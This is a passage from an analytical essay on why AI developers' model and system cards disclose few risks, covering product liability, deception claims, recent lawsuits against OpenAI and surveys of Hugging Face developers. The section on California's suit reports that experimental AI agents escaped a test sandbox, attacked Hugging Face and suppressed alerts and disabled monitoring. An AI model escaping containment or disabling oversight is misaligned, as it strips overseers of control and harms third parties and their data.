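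The case supports the first premise, since the family's lawyers used a published test result as evidence within months. It is a weaker argument for publishing less. The lawyers' accusation depends on the contrast between a perfect score and a much lower one. They say OpenAI first revealed in the GPT-5 card that the perfect score came from single prompts. If that is right, a fuller statement at the start, such as "100% on single prompts; not tested in longer conversations", would have made it harder to accuse OpenAI of creating a false impression. Parents and schools could also have seen what the score didn't cover. The drawback for OpenAI is that anyone could then have asked why it hadn't tested longer conversations.

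The family also alleges in the complaint that OpenAI kept GPT-4o available, including to minors, after acknowledging the weakness. In the worked example, disclosing a risk without fixing it was the most expensive of the three choices. OpenAI would presumably reply that it responded by introducing parental controls after the family sued. The family's lawyers call those controls ineffective, and a jury considering a later injury would have to decide whether the controls counted as a fix.

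The threat of liability may discourage companies from disclosing risks voluntarily, but lawsuits can bring out information they would rather keep private. The Raines allege that OpenAI squeezed months of planned safety testing into one week to launch GPT-4o before a Google event, and Ramakrishnan notes that many other complaints against OpenAI include similar claims. Plaintiffs have a strong reason to investigate a company's decisions because proof of serious wrongdoing can bring punitive damages. However, this information comes out only after someone has been hurt, which is too late to help a customer choose a model.

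### Whether lawyers soften model cards

The third premise, that developers and their lawyers foresee all this, is very plausible. Casper and colleagues quote a 2016 guide from FindLaw, a legal information site, on writing company documents that reduce the risk of lawsuits. In one example, an engineer emails a supervisor about a possible design flaw, and the email later implicates the company "when a lawsuit arises". Casper and colleagues point out that the guide uses "when" rather than "if".

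They conclude that companies will tend to avoid recording dangers unless the law requires it. If it did, they argue, the same fear of discovery would benefit the public, because companies that had to keep records a court could examine would have a reason to behave well enough for those records to look good.

However, the FindLaw guide gives companies general advice and does not discuss model cards. Ramakrishnan argues mainly from incentives and from earlier lawsuits over toxic substances, where scholars have explained why a company might rationally decide not to test. None of this shows that a lawyer at an AI company has ever removed or softened a warning in a model card.

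Direct evidence that lawyers remove warnings from model cards might be an earlier draft with a lawyer's changes, or testimony from an employee whose warning the legal department had cut. Such evidence would be hard to get even if the practice were common. Communications between a company and its lawyers are usually privileged, so the other side in a lawsuit can't demand them, and employees may have signed confidentiality agreements. The shortage of direct evidence is therefore only weak evidence that lawyers leave model cards alone, but it also means that their influence is unproven.

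The cards offer a rough test of the fourth premise. If fear of lawsuits were the main reason for silence, the developers with the most to lose should disclose the least. On Hugging Face the pattern is closer to the opposite. Most of the empty risk sections in 2024 were unfilled templates, many probably on hobby projects that hardly anyone would sue over. Legal caution is unlikely to explain a published risk heading with the template's instructions still underneath it. Among the most downloaded models, the cards from Meta and Google contained many safety keywords, although both companies are rich and easy to sue in the United States.

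OpenAI has also continued to publish unflattering results since the Raines sued. Its November 2026 card for the child-safety classifier reports the racial gap in detection, a result that a plaintiff could quote. The worked example would roughly predict this disclosure, because platforms can compensate for the weakness.

None of this shows how much more the companies would publish if they didn't fear lawsuits. Ramakrishnan claims only that liability discourages disclosure, and a company can disclose a lot while still withholding the results that worry it most. The contents of system cards are consistent with that. For example, OpenAI's card for GPT-6 Astra has very little on false statements, which could already be harming customers who might sue. But OpenAI's safety framework would produce much the same balance of topics even without any fear of lawsuits.

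## Liability for safety claims and the pull towards vague wording

If a company promises that its model won't do something and the model does it, customers or the government may bring a deception claim. Publishing a weakness also carries legal risk, because it can help prove what the company knew. A lawyer worried about both risks has a reason to prefer vague wording that admits few weaknesses and makes few promises.

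### What a deception claim must show

Laws differ from state to state, but a deception claim usually depends on whether the company's statement or omission was likely to mislead a reasonable person, and whether the point was important enough to affect what people bought or how they used it.

California's Unfair Competition Law is the main example for AI, since OpenAI and Anthropic both have their headquarters in the state. The law bars unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. A statement only has to be likely to deceive members of the public to count as fraudulent under this law, so an honest mistake can be enough. In an ordinary fraud case, the plaintiff must show that the defendant knew the statement was false or didn't care whether it was true.

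The state's attorney general can sue without finding anyone who believed the statement. Private plaintiffs must have lost money or property, and if they allege deception, they must generally show that they relied on the statement. They can win refunds and court orders but not damages. Only public officials can seek civil penalties of up to $2,500 per violation.

The total penalty depends on how a court counts violations. In 2022 a California appeals court upheld about $302 million in penalties against Johnson & Johnson for misleading doctors and patients about pelvic mesh implants, at $1,250 for each of more than 240,000 violations. Many of the violations involved the implants' printed instructions, which left out serious complications the company knew about. Those instructions were technical documents for professional readers, much like model cards.

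Arguing that a system card is research and not advertising may not protect a developer in California. In Kasky v. Nike (2002), the state's highest court allowed a suit over press releases and letters about factory conditions, because Nike was making factual claims about its own business to potential customers. A system card released on launch day arguably makes the same kind of claims to potential customers.

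Companies can defend vague safety statements in court more easily than specific ones. Courts often dismiss legal claims over statements such as "we care deeply about safety", which lawyers call puffery, because no reasonable person would treat them as facts. "The model never gives instructions for self-harm" is much easier to challenge because anyone can test it.

### California's suit over monitoring and safeguards

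In July 2026, AI agents running on experimental OpenAI models escaped the company's test environment and attacked Hugging Face. About 700 agents took part over roughly two and a half days, according to the lawsuit that California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, filed on November 16. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports that he is suing under the Unfair Competition Law and the state's public nuisance law, which covers interference with a community's shared rights.

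The deception claim in California Attorney General Bonta's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* is that OpenAI misleadingly and repeatedly assured users and the public that it monitored its models robustly and tested them in secure sandboxes. Bonta alleges that OpenAI broke its internal policies and ignored or missed signs of escaped agents in the weeks before the attack. By OpenAI's own account, it learned that it had lost control only when Hugging Face told it about the attack days later.

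Bonta's introduction describes these assurances without naming a system card, but he uses other OpenAI publications, as Boone reported in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (2026). In October OpenAI disclosed that agents working inside the company had been able to suppress alerts and disable monitoring. A month later it published research finding that models become harder to supervise as they become more capable. Both findings would have been appropriate in a system card. Both came out after July, so they are weak evidence of what OpenAI knew when it gave the earlier assurances, but a deception claim under this law doesn't require proof of knowledge.

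According to Xinhua, Bonta also says that OpenAI acknowledged to his investigators more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing, but had publicly disclosed only 27. If both figures count the same kind of incident over the same period, the public heard about no more than a third of them. OpenAI may have found some of the others later, or used a narrower definition in public. A partial count can mislead people who take it for the full one. A company can avoid this by stating what it counted, up to what date, and whether it is still looking for more.

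Small gaps in wording also matter in assurances. According to Xinhua's summary, OpenAI said that the July attack did not affect customer data, while Hugging Face said that the agents had accessed five customer datasets. Both statements can be true if OpenAI meant only its own customers, but Hugging Face customers needed to know whether the assurance covered them.

OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, told the Associated Press that the suit appears to single out the company over a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified. He said that OpenAI had published detailed technical and independent reports since the attack and strengthened its safeguards. However, *California sues OpenAI over AI agents' summer hacking spree* (Johnson, 2026) quotes Bonta's allegation that OpenAI answered subpoenas with "a smattering of publicly available information", blog posts and redacted messages.

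Bonta is asking for $2,500 per violation from each of two defendants, the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group. The total would be $50,000 if a court counted ten misleading statements as ten violations, but $50 million if it counted one violation for each of 10,000 Californians who saw them. He also wants OpenAI to give up any profits from the alleged violations and to change how it operates, which could cost it far more.

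### State suits over ChatGPT's safety

A month earlier, on October 14, the attorneys general of Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia sued OpenAI in their own state courts. They coordinated the suits, which share lawyers and long identical passages. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) describes the main charge as making unfounded safety claims about a harmful product. The alleged harms include encouraging suicide and violence and giving dangerous medical advice.

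Each state relies on its own laws. Nebraska, for example, is suing under its Consumer Protection Act, its Uniform Deceptive Trade Practices Act and a law on designing online services for children, according to KVSH's *Hilgers Files Suit Against ChatGPT* (2026). The states want civil penalties, damages and changes to ChatGPT. Xinhua's *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks* (2026) reports that some also want to restrict self-improving models unless OpenAI can show that the models are aligned with human values. Texas also sued OpenAI and Sam Altman under consumer protection law that month, according to Law360's *Texas Sues OpenAI, Altman Over ChatGPT Safety Claims*.

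According to Bernard and Hendrix, the eight states say that several things gave a false impression of safety, including OpenAI's nonprofit status, the age ratings it claimed for its app and its pledge to devote more of its computing power to safety research. The states say OpenAI didn't keep that pledge. They also cite its admissions about the Hugging Face attack. Bernard and Hendrix don't mention a system card among the evidence.

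Florida's suit, from June, shows in more detail how a state builds such a case. The Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) quotes OpenAI's web pages on safety and parental controls, its LinkedIn posts and Altman's description of GPT-5 as a "team of Ph.D. level experts in your pocket". It also describes adverts in which ChatGPT helps to run a farm and a tamale business, and objects that they don't disclose that ChatGPT can be wrong. Its account of the marketing doesn't quote a system card, and the most technical claim it includes is from a launch post, which said that OpenAI's ChatGPT agent "notably surpasses human performance" on realistic data science tasks.

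Florida then compares these claims with outside research, citing a study of chatbots, including ChatGPT, in which about 45% of answers to questions about the news contained errors. This supports the general point about reliability, but the figure isn't ChatGPT's own error rate and doesn't cover data science, so it is hard to use it to disprove an advert about that task.

In response to the eight states suing it, OpenAI says it has "industry-leading age-specific protections" and will keep adding to them (quoted in Newsroom America, *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens*, 2026). It also says that "no system can be perfect", which is true of every product and doesn't commit the company to anything.

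These suits focus on the pages and adverts that ordinary customers see, so the direct threat to system cards may be small, but the indirect threat is larger. If a company advertises a reliable assistant while its system card reports frequent errors, it has published both the promise and the contradicting evidence needed for a deception claim. It can fix this by toning down the advert or softening the card, and the sales department will probably prefer to soften the card. The Raine family's lawyers, who quoted the GPT-5 system card, had already used the contrast between two of OpenAI's own test scores in this way.

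### General warnings as evidence against developers

In November, four nonprofits sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI companies. The states accuse OpenAI of overstating its safety, but the nonprofits' lawyers open Platkin LLP's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* by quoting what the developers have said about danger and agreeing with it. "Defendants have been frank about where this leaves us", they write.

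The statements in the complaint come from interviews, blog posts, company papers and a securities filing, and its opening cites no system card. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, put the chance of AI going very badly at about 25%. A Google DeepMind paper discussed harms that could "permanently destroy humanity". In a filing for its planned sale of shares, Anthropic told investors that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident. The nonprofits, which include Public Citizen and the Heat Initiative, are asking for a court order but no money.

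These warnings are closer to generic disclaimers on a very large scale, and none describes a particular failure in a particular model. The nonprofits still use them to argue that the companies know they can't control their systems. Bonta argues similarly in the California complaint, noting that OpenAI has warned of AI-powered cyberattacks for nearly a decade and calling the attack on Hugging Face "entirely foreseeable". A general warning can therefore show that a developer knew about a type of danger, even if it is too vague to help anyone avoid it.

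These suits are recent, and the allegations are unproven. A court could decide that the nonprofits' quotations are opinions about the future of AI and have little bearing on whether the companies broke the law.

### Four ways to word a risk

A single lawsuit can test a developer's wording in several ways. In Tech Justice Law's *Michael Lines v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026), one man brings two failure-to-warn claims, one in strict liability and one in negligence, alongside a claim under the Unfair Competition Law. The company with the contract summarizer has to think about both kinds of claim when it decides what to write about missed deadlines:

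| Choice | Example | Failure to warn | Deception |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specific admission | "Missed or misstated a deadline in 8% of long contracts" | Strongest warning, but shows that the company knew | Hard to attack if accurate |
| Specific assurance | "Finds every deadline" | No warning, and users may check less | Easy to attack after one missed deadline |
| Generic disclaimer | "May produce inaccurate summaries" | Some warning, perhaps too little | Little to disprove |
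| Silence | Nothing about deadlines | No warning | No statement to disprove, but an omission can mislead |

The generic disclaimer looks like the safest choice on both counts. Unlike silence, it gives the company's lawyers a sentence to show the jury, with little downside. It makes no promise that would be broken if the model missed a deadline in a contract, and it doesn't reveal that the company had measured the problem and sold the product anyway. A lawyer who expects to defend the company, and who won't be using the model to summarize contracts, might well choose it.

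Promises about safeguards, like promises about performance, can be used against the developer that makes them. Fortune (2026) reported in February that the Midas Project, a watchdog group, had accused OpenAI of breaking its own safety commitments when it launched GPT-5.3-Codex. California law now makes such commitments binding on large developers. OpenAI's rating of the model as a high cybersecurity risk supported the accusation, because its safety framework linked special safeguards to such ratings. A vaguer framework would have made the accusation harder to support.

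The claim "finds every deadline" is a problem because it covers every contract anyone might upload. The company could instead write that version 2.1 found every deadline in a test of 200 two-page leases. This stays true even if the model misses a deadline the following week. Readers can also judge how far to trust the result, since 200 successes in a row are compatible with a failure rate of up to about 1.5%. The statement would still be misleading if the company had also tested long contracts and withheld the results.

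Vague assurances can also create legal risk. Bonta's complaint challenges OpenAI's unquantified claims of "robust monitoring". OpenAI could argue that "robust" is puffery, but a court might decide that customers would take it to mean somebody would notice hundreds of agents attacking another company. Stating what share of test runs the company monitored and how quickly staff looked at alerts would give the public more information and leave less room for argument about what the company had promised.

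There is little direct evidence that fear of deception claims has shaped the wording of model cards. OpenAI changed "strong protections" to "protections" in its cards for image generators, which may reflect legal caution or ordinary copy-editing. The caveat about reliability that OpenAI added to its GPT-6 Astra card protects the company, but it is also correct. The suits of autumn 2026 can't explain the generic disclaimers that developers were writing years earlier. They could affect future cards, and OpenAI published its system card for GPT-6.2 only a day after Bonta sued.

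### Whether a vague warning is adequate

The case for the generic disclaimer assumes that a court will accept it as a warning, but courts ask whether a warning was adequate. Section 2(c) of the Restatement (Third) of Torts: Products Liability, a summary of US law that many courts follow, treats a product as defective if reasonable instructions or warnings could have reduced or avoided a foreseeable risk, and if leaving them out makes the product not reasonably safe. The official commentary adds that courts should consider a warning's content, clarity and forcefulness, and who is likely to use the product.

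The contract company would do badly by this standard. A customer couldn't have worked out which summaries to check from "May produce inaccurate summaries." The customer's lawyer could show the jury the specific warning the company might have written, including the advice to split long contracts into parts. That warning would have cost nothing to print and would probably have prevented most of the missed deadlines.

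The company can reasonably reply that makers don't have to warn people about dangers that are obvious or widely known, and almost everyone has heard that AI makes mistakes. Too many warnings can also hide the important ones. This defense works best for errors in general, because a customer can know that AI makes mistakes without knowing that this model tends to drop deadlines from contracts longer than 40 pages.

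Writing that a failure "may" happen can cause legal trouble when the company already knows that it does. In 2021 a federal appeals court let investors sue Alphabet, Google's parent company, partly because the company had described privacy and security problems as risks that could arise when it had already discovered a flaw exposing users' data. That case was about securities law, and consumer courts may not follow it, but the reasoning closely fits model cards. A developer that has counted 32 bad summaries in 400 and writes that errors "may" occur is also describing a known failure as only a possibility.

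A generic disclaimer best protects a company that knows nothing more specific about a risk. Once the company has tested for that risk, the disclaimer protects it mainly if nobody finds the results. This strengthens the incentive not to test, which was already the most worrying effect of liability.

### Whether the injured person could have read the card

Even a well-written warning may make no legal difference if the person using the product never learns what it says. In Ramirez v. Plough (1993), a mother gave aspirin to her baby, who developed a severe illness that the English label warned about. She read only Spanish and hadn't asked anyone to translate the label. The California Supreme Court found that its wording couldn't have caused the injury, because she never learned what it said.

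A developer could likewise argue that a better warning in its system card would have made no difference, since few teenagers who talk to a chatbot will have read the card. But many courts let plaintiffs argue that the warning was in the wrong place, which avoids the question of whether they read it. A short notice in the chat window when a long conversation turns to self-harm would be more relevant to such a case than anything in the card.

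Companies that build products on a model are in a different position. Their engineers can be expected to read its card, and the developer often has no other way to reach the people who use the final product. Under California law, a supplier can meet its duty to warn by adequately warning a knowledgeable business buyer, if it reasonably relies on the buyer to pass the warning on. A specific card could therefore shift much of the responsibility to a company that ignored it. A generic disclaimer is much less useful because it gives the buyer nothing specific to pass on.

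Some victims could not have used a warning, however well written. Hugging Face was not a customer for the experimental models that attacked it, and people attacked by a user with a chatbot's help have no reason to read the chatbot's model card. Their claims depend on whether the developer built and supervised the model carefully. Bonta's public nuisance claim likewise doesn't require anyone to have read or believed what OpenAI wrote.

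## Commercial reasons for saying little

Many developers would say little about risks even if nobody could sue them. Writing a good risk section takes time, and few employers or users reward it. The person writing it may not know how the model fails, and customers may switch to a rival if the developer admits a risk. Surveys and interviews support all three explanations, but mostly for developers who publish on open platforms such as Hugging Face, and much less is known about the leading laboratories.

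### Little time and little reward

For *When Model Release Meets Model Reuse*, Ajibode, Ben Sghaier and colleagues (2026) surveyed 50 people who publish language models on Hugging Face. Only 22% said they had fully documented more than four-fifths of their models. The survey also asked what got in the way:

| Barrier to complete documentation | Always or often |
|---|---|
| Time pressure or deadlines | 64.1% |
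| Technical complexity of capturing all the details | 38.5% |
| No clear standard for what to include | 28.2% |
| Little demand for detailed documentation | 28.2% |
| Uncertainty about what is safe or appropriate to disclose | 17.9% |
| Documentation feels unnecessary for this model | 15.4% |
| Competitive concerns | 12.8% |

Developers cited time pressure five times as often as competition. This comparison appears to be based on answers from only 39 people, and just 7% of the developers invited took part. The question was also about documentation in general, and developers may find it easier to blame a deadline than to admit hiding a weakness.

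Users value documentation. Ajibode and colleagues also surveyed 95 people who had built software with Hugging Face models, and 31.6% of them put incomplete or unclear documentation among their top three concerns. Some said they abandon a model if they can't find the information they need. But a developer who gives a model away loses no money when a user abandons it, and probably never finds out.

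Any commercial benefit from a good model card may come from sections other than those on risk. Wu and colleagues found that a model's popularity was most closely linked to documentation that helps people understand the model, try it, trace it to related work and cite it. They did not measure risk sections separately, and popularity may lead to more careful documentation rather than the reverse.

Weak incentives to document AI systems predate the current AI boom. *Improving governance outcomes through AI documentation* (Winecoff and Bogen, 2024) reviewed 37 proposed documentation formats and 22 empirical studies of their use. In these studies, practitioners often thought documentation counted less toward promotion than product work, and the people who wrote it were often not the ones who benefited from it. Under time pressure, some reused text about a different system or left questions blank.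 Those who left the writing until the end had often forgotten the details.

Time pressure was still the most common barrier in Ajibode and colleagues' survey, which ran in April and May 2026, even though language models can now draft much of a card. One reason may be that someone still has to find the model's failures.

### Writers who don't know the risks

Tang, Li and colleagues (2025) interviewed 13 developers of generative models in the United States and Europe for *Navigating Uncertainties*. Most adapted existing models, and several published models as a hobby while working in the industry. The sample is too small to show how common any view is, and people who agree to discuss documentation for an hour probably care about it more than most developers do. But the interviews help explain why developers leave risk sections empty or vague.

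An ethics team tried to provoke one developer's model into producing offensive content, then helped write the section on bias, risks and limitations. The developers wrote every other section themselves. The developer said that people who build models don't necessarily have the training to evaluate such risks and don't know where to start.

Developers without a safety team had less to report. An academic developer described a group that had looked for problems by trying out its model informally. The group didn't know what kinds of facts the model invented or how often, so it wasn't hiding anything more specific when it gave only a generic warning that such models tend to invent facts and that users shouldn't rely on them.

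Others reported whatever was easy to measure. One developer ran a standard test for bias by gender, race and age because it took little work and other developers had used it. The same developer didn't report how often the model described things that weren't in a picture, partly because other companies rarely reported this. Such results will stay unreported if every developer waits for others to publish theirs first.

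Developers can also assume that testing is somebody else's job. One developer didn't report bias because the training data was public and guessed that other people might be checking for it. Winecoff and Bogen found related problems in earlier research, where practitioners who misunderstood how bias arises wrote that it wasn't relevant to their work.

### Cards as marketing

Some developers leave out weaknesses they could have reported. When Tang and colleagues asked one why a card had no detailed limitations, the developer said people already understood that language models are unpredictable, and asked "why would anyone want to share their weaknesses". Another developer, at a startup that sells small, efficient models, thought bias and invented facts could be measured but said the company was concentrating on efficiency first.

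At another company, product managers helped decide how the documentation presented the model. A developer there complained that some competitors published only the more lenient of two scores on an instruction-following test. A reader comparing the cards could easily mistake the lenient score for the strict one.

Readers gave the developers little reason to behave differently. One team had removed data from people who opted out and had tested its model with hostile prompts. Users said the resulting section on bias and limitations was good but not necessary.

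A leading laboratory's warning can also help its rivals. *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals* (Ding, 2026) analyzes a theoretical model in which a laboratory has verified that its AI has a dangerous capability. Publishing a warning lets others prepare defenses, but it also reveals how far the laboratory's research has progressed, so a rival may invest sooner. In the model, more advanced laboratories have more to lose from this and withhold warnings more often.

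Ding's argument is theoretical, and laboratories sometimes publish such warnings, as Anthropic did about Claude Mythos Preview's hacking ability. Such a warning can also advertise how capable a model is, whereas admitting that a model overlooks deadlines in contracts has no such benefit. This may be one reason, along with the companies' safety frameworks, that system cards devote much more space to dangerous capabilities than to everyday errors.

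Similar concerns apply to disclosing how laboratories use models internally. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) notes that publishing details could reveal a company's working methods to competitors, but that openness can also earn trust.

### Risk sections and leaderboard scores

If marketing affects what developers write, the effect should be easiest to see where they compete in public. Chakraborti, Prestoza and colleagues (2025) looked for this effect in *Responsible AI in the OSS* (open-source software). They collected data on 700,072 Hugging Face repositories in June 2024 and identified 456,545 models that seemed ready to use. After excluding template text, they found evaluation results for 15.9% of these models and information on risks for 2.2%.

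They then kept only the models whose size and amount of training data they could establish and that met strict definitions of open source, which require openness about training data. This left 7,092 models, of which 23.2% had evaluation results and 7.9% had information on risks. (The number of models in the paper's abstract is 7,902, apparently because two digits were swapped.)

Chakraborti and colleagues wanted to know whether the two went together. Large teams might be more likely to write both, for example, so a simple comparison could mislead. They used logistic regression, a method that estimates how one feature is related to the odds of an outcome while holding others constant. Their controls were:

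- the model's size, amount of training data, type and subject area
- the developer's team size, number of published models and kind of organization
- the model's likes and the number of apps built on it
- the project's age, updates, discussions and outside contributions
- whether the card reported carbon emissions
- whether the model had a tag for sexual or otherwise unsuitable content

With these controls, models with evaluation results had about 2.5 times the odds of documenting risks. The paper calls this 149.2% "more likely", but the figure refers to odds. A model that would otherwise have a 5% chance of documenting risks would have about a 12% chance, slightly less than 2.5 times as high.

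Testing a model may make developers more aware of its weaknesses, but the link between testing and documenting risks could also reflect general diligence. Models with reported carbon emissions had almost nine times the odds of having documented risks, even though calculating emissions doesn't reveal how a model fails.

The pattern was different among the 789 sampled models that had been submitted to Hugging Face's Open LLM Leaderboard. From May 2023 to June 2024, the leaderboard ranked language models by their average score on six tests, including school science, mathematics and common sense. Only 8.7% of the 789 models came with risk documentation, and higher-scoring models were less likely to have it. This analysis also controlled for how many times a developer had submitted the model, the numerical precision used in the test and whether anyone had flagged the entry for cheating.

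A one-standard-deviation increase in accuracy was associated with 53.4% lower odds of documenting risks. If a model had an 8.7% chance of having its risks documented, that chance would fall to about 4.3%.

The study recorded what the cards contained, not what developers knew or why they left something out, so it doesn't prove that developers of high-scoring models hid risks to protect their ranking. Developers focused on raising a score may never have looked for risks. Chakraborti and colleagues cite earlier research by Hugging Face in which people found the risk section the longest and hardest part of a card to complete. If a leaderboard gives no credit for this work, developers could skip it without meaning to conceal anything.

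The result is also fragile. Only about 69 of the 789 models documented risks, and the analysis used 24 variables to explain which ones did. That is fewer than three documented cases per variable, while a common rule of thumb is at least ten. More than 7,000 models had completed all six tests, so the 789 are also a small and unusually open minority. The finding fits the marketing explanation, but the analysis should be repeated on a larger sample before anyone relies on the size of the effect.

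### Why competition should force disclosure

Economic theory predicts that sellers will reveal their weaknesses even if no law requires it. Grossman (1981) illustrated this in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* with a seller of boxed apples. Buyers can see that a box can hold up to 100 apples, and they know the seller has counted them. If the seller labels the box "at least six", buyers should assume it holds exactly six, because a seller with seven would have said so. If there is no label, they should assume the box is empty. The seller therefore does best by printing the true number.

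Milgrom published a similar result the same year. Economists call it "unraveling", because silence becomes harder to maintain as each seller speaks up.

Suppose five companies sell contract summarizers that miss a deadline in 1%, 2%, 3%, 4% and 5% of contracts. Each company knows its own rate and can prove it at no cost. Buyers know the five rates but not which company has which. They assume that a silent company has the average rate of all the silent ones:

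| Models still silent | Rate buyers assume | Next to speak |
|---|---|---|
| 1%, 2%, 3%, 4%, 5% | 3% | The 1% model |
| 2%, 3%, 4%, 5% | 3.5% | The 2% model |
| 3%, 4%, 5% | 4% | The 3% model |
| 4%, 5% | 4.5% | The 4% model |
| 5% | 5% | None |

The company with the 1% model discloses its rate first because buyers are treating its product as three times worse than it is. Its disclosure makes the remaining companies look worse, which gives the next one a reason to disclose. Eventually only the worst company is silent, and buyers can work out its rate anyway.

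A generic disclaimer wouldn't help any of these companies. "May produce inaccurate summaries" is true of all five models, so a buyer who reasons this way would treat it the same as no disclosure.

Real model cards don't look like this. *Quality Disclosure and Certification* (Dranove and Jin, 2010) lists eight assumptions behind the theory and explains why markets often don't meet them. One is that disclosure costs nothing. Suppose that proving a failure rate costs $60,000, and that each percentage point off the rate buyers assume is worth $100,000 in sales. When only the two worst companies are silent, buyers assume a rate of 4.5% for both. The company whose actual rate is 4% would gain half a point, or $50,000, by disclosing it. That is less than the cost of proving it, so the company stays silent.

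Buyers also have to treat silence with suspicion. *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2021) tested whether people do this, in experiments where one participant could reveal information to another or withhold it. Participants revealed good news and withheld bad news, and many recipients weren't suspicious enough of silence unless they received repeated feedback. A customer who buys a summarizer may get no feedback until an error in a summary causes a contract to renew by mistake.

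Even a minority of trusting buyers can stop the unraveling early. If half the buyers assume that a silent company's model is average, at 3%, and the other half assume 4.5%, the average assumption is 3.75%. Silence then makes both the 4% and 5% models look better than they are, so neither company has a reason to disclose, even if disclosure is free.

The theory also holds only if every seller knows the quality of its own product and buyers know that it does. On Hugging Face, where most risk sections are unfilled templates, a blank section usually means that the developer didn't assess the risks. A developer who has found a serious problem can therefore leave the section blank and look like the many who never checked.

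Even a company with good results may have reasons not to publish them. Dranove and Jin describe research suggesting that a seller may withhold a high score because buyers will expect an update later, when the score might be lower. They also discuss cigarette makers, who were reluctant to disclose long-term harm even if their own brand was less harmful than others, because the news could reduce demand for all cigarettes. Similarly, a company that advertises that its summarizer misses fewer deadlines than its rivals' reminds customers that every summarizer misses some.

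### Claims that nobody can check

The most important assumption for model cards is that buyers can check what sellers tell them. Grossman limited this part of the theory to truthful statements that anyone can easily verify, such as the weight of a diamond. A doctor's claim to be the best in the world at treating ulcers doesn't qualify, because it isn't clear what "best" means.

If nobody can check the five companies' claims and lying has no consequences, all five will say 1%, because a company that said anything higher would lose customers. Buyers who understand this will ignore the claims and assume every model has the average rate of 3%. The company whose model really has a 1% rate can't charge more for it and has little reason to pay for the tests that would prove it.

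An honest company can do even worse. If it admits that its model misses deadlines in 4% of contracts, buyers may believe it, because companies rarely exaggerate their own failures. It would then look worse than rivals whose models miss more but who haven't said so. The developer who asked why anyone would share their weaknesses therefore has a sound commercial argument, at least until buyers can check everyone's claims.

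How easily a claim can be checked may explain much of what model cards contain. Anyone with the model and the test questions can rerun a standard benchmark, and community members looked for cheating on the Open LLM Leaderboard. Competition therefore gives developers a reason to publish accuracy scores. Checking a claimed failure rate on long contracts, by contrast, would require hundreds of contracts and a lawyer to read them. Most risks have no public ranking and no easy way to check a claim, so developers gain little by making claims about them.

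Deception law penalizes false claims, but only if somebody discovers that they are false (the next section covers ways to check). For cases where buyers can't verify quality but can see when a product breaks down, Grossman proposed that the seller offer a warranty. A summarizer company could promise a refund for each missed deadline, but only a company with a good model could afford to make the refund generous. For a customer with 50 contracts a month, the company with the 1% model would expect to pay one refund every two months, and the company with the 5% model would expect to pay five in the same period.

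One developer told Tang and colleagues that the ideal license for an AI model would free its owner from all responsibility for how people use it. In Grossman's theory, buyers should take a missing warranty as a bad sign, but people who download free software rarely expect a warranty, so they learn little about a particular model from its absence.

### Legal and commercial explanations compared

Fear of lawsuits and fear of lost sales would both lead developers to say little about risks, so a short risk section doesn't show which is responsible. The best evidence comes from cases where the two fears would lead developers to disclose different things.

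Individuals published about 88% of the 456,545 models that Chakraborti and colleagues judged ready to use, and very few of these models had information on risks. A hobbyist, such as a student uploading a class project, has little reason to expect a lawsuit and no sales to lose. The blank sections are therefore weak evidence that developers fear lawsuits or lost sales, and lack of time, knowledge and reward explains them better.

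Some part-time developers do worry about liability, however. Tang and colleagues interviewed one who asked whether a model's creator or its user would be liable for misuse, and another whose team pasted the same disclaimer into every card, "just in case", to make clear that it wasn't liable for anything. This suggests that developers who worry about liability add boilerplate more often than they leave sections blank.

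The developer at the startup selling efficient models said the company did more extensive testing on models built for particular customers, who were paying and asked for proof that the models worked in the cases they cared about most. For its public models, it relied on standard benchmarks and told users to check the results in their own setting. If fear of lawsuits were the main influence, the company might have been more reluctant to create test records for paying customers, who have contracts and money at stake. This is only one company, and showing a customer that a model works is different from publishing where it fails.

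Comparing companies in general with other developers can't separate the effect of lawsuits from that of competition, because companies face both. In Chakraborti and colleagues' full sample, companies were not significantly less likely than other developers to document risks. Among the leaderboard models, companies' odds of documenting risks were about 80% lower, other things being equal. Companies can be sued whether or not they enter a leaderboard, so the difference points towards competition, but it is based on the same small number of documented cases.

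Ajibode and colleagues' survey doesn't settle the question either, because liability wasn't among the barriers it listed. The closest was uncertainty about what is safe or appropriate to disclose, which 17.9% of respondents said was always or often a barrier. Some of them may have been thinking of lawsuits, and others of misuse or a client's secrets.

The evidence is weakest for the leading laboratories, where both pressures are probably strongest. Participants in a workshop described in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) said that, without legal protection, developers may have strong reasons to suppress information about risks. Their statement is an informed opinion about incentives and doesn't show what any company has withheld. Even Ramakrishnan thinks market pressure alone explains a lot.

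On Hugging Face, then, fear of legal liability probably explains some of the disclaimers but few of the blank sections. At a large company, a lawyer and a sales manager could object to the same warning for different reasons. If the company's warnings couldn't be used against it in court, the lawyer would be satisfied, but the sales manager would still want the warning removed.

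## What it would take to verify a model card

A company can't charge more for a contract summarizer that misses deadlines in only 1% of contracts until buyers can check that figure. They need several kinds of evidence, because a model card can mislead in several ways. The company may have invented the result, or tested a different version of the model from the one it now sells. The test may have been too easy to reveal the problem. The company may have left out worse results, or its safeguards may have stopped working after release.

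| Question | What a checker needs |
|---|---|
| Did the company run the test and get the stated result? | The test items, prompts, scoring rules and raw answers, or a technical proof |
| Did it test the model it now sells? | A way to match the tested model and settings with the live product |
| Does the test measure the stated risk? | A full description of the test, and knowledge of how people use the product |
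| Did the company leave out unfavorable results? | Complete test records and interviews with staff |
| Did the safeguards work after release? | Logs from the live product, alerts, incident reports and a history of changes |

An outsider who reads a good description of a test can see that a test on two-page leases is a poor guide to 40-page contracts, but can't tell from any description whether the company ran a second test and withheld the results.

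### Claims precise enough to check

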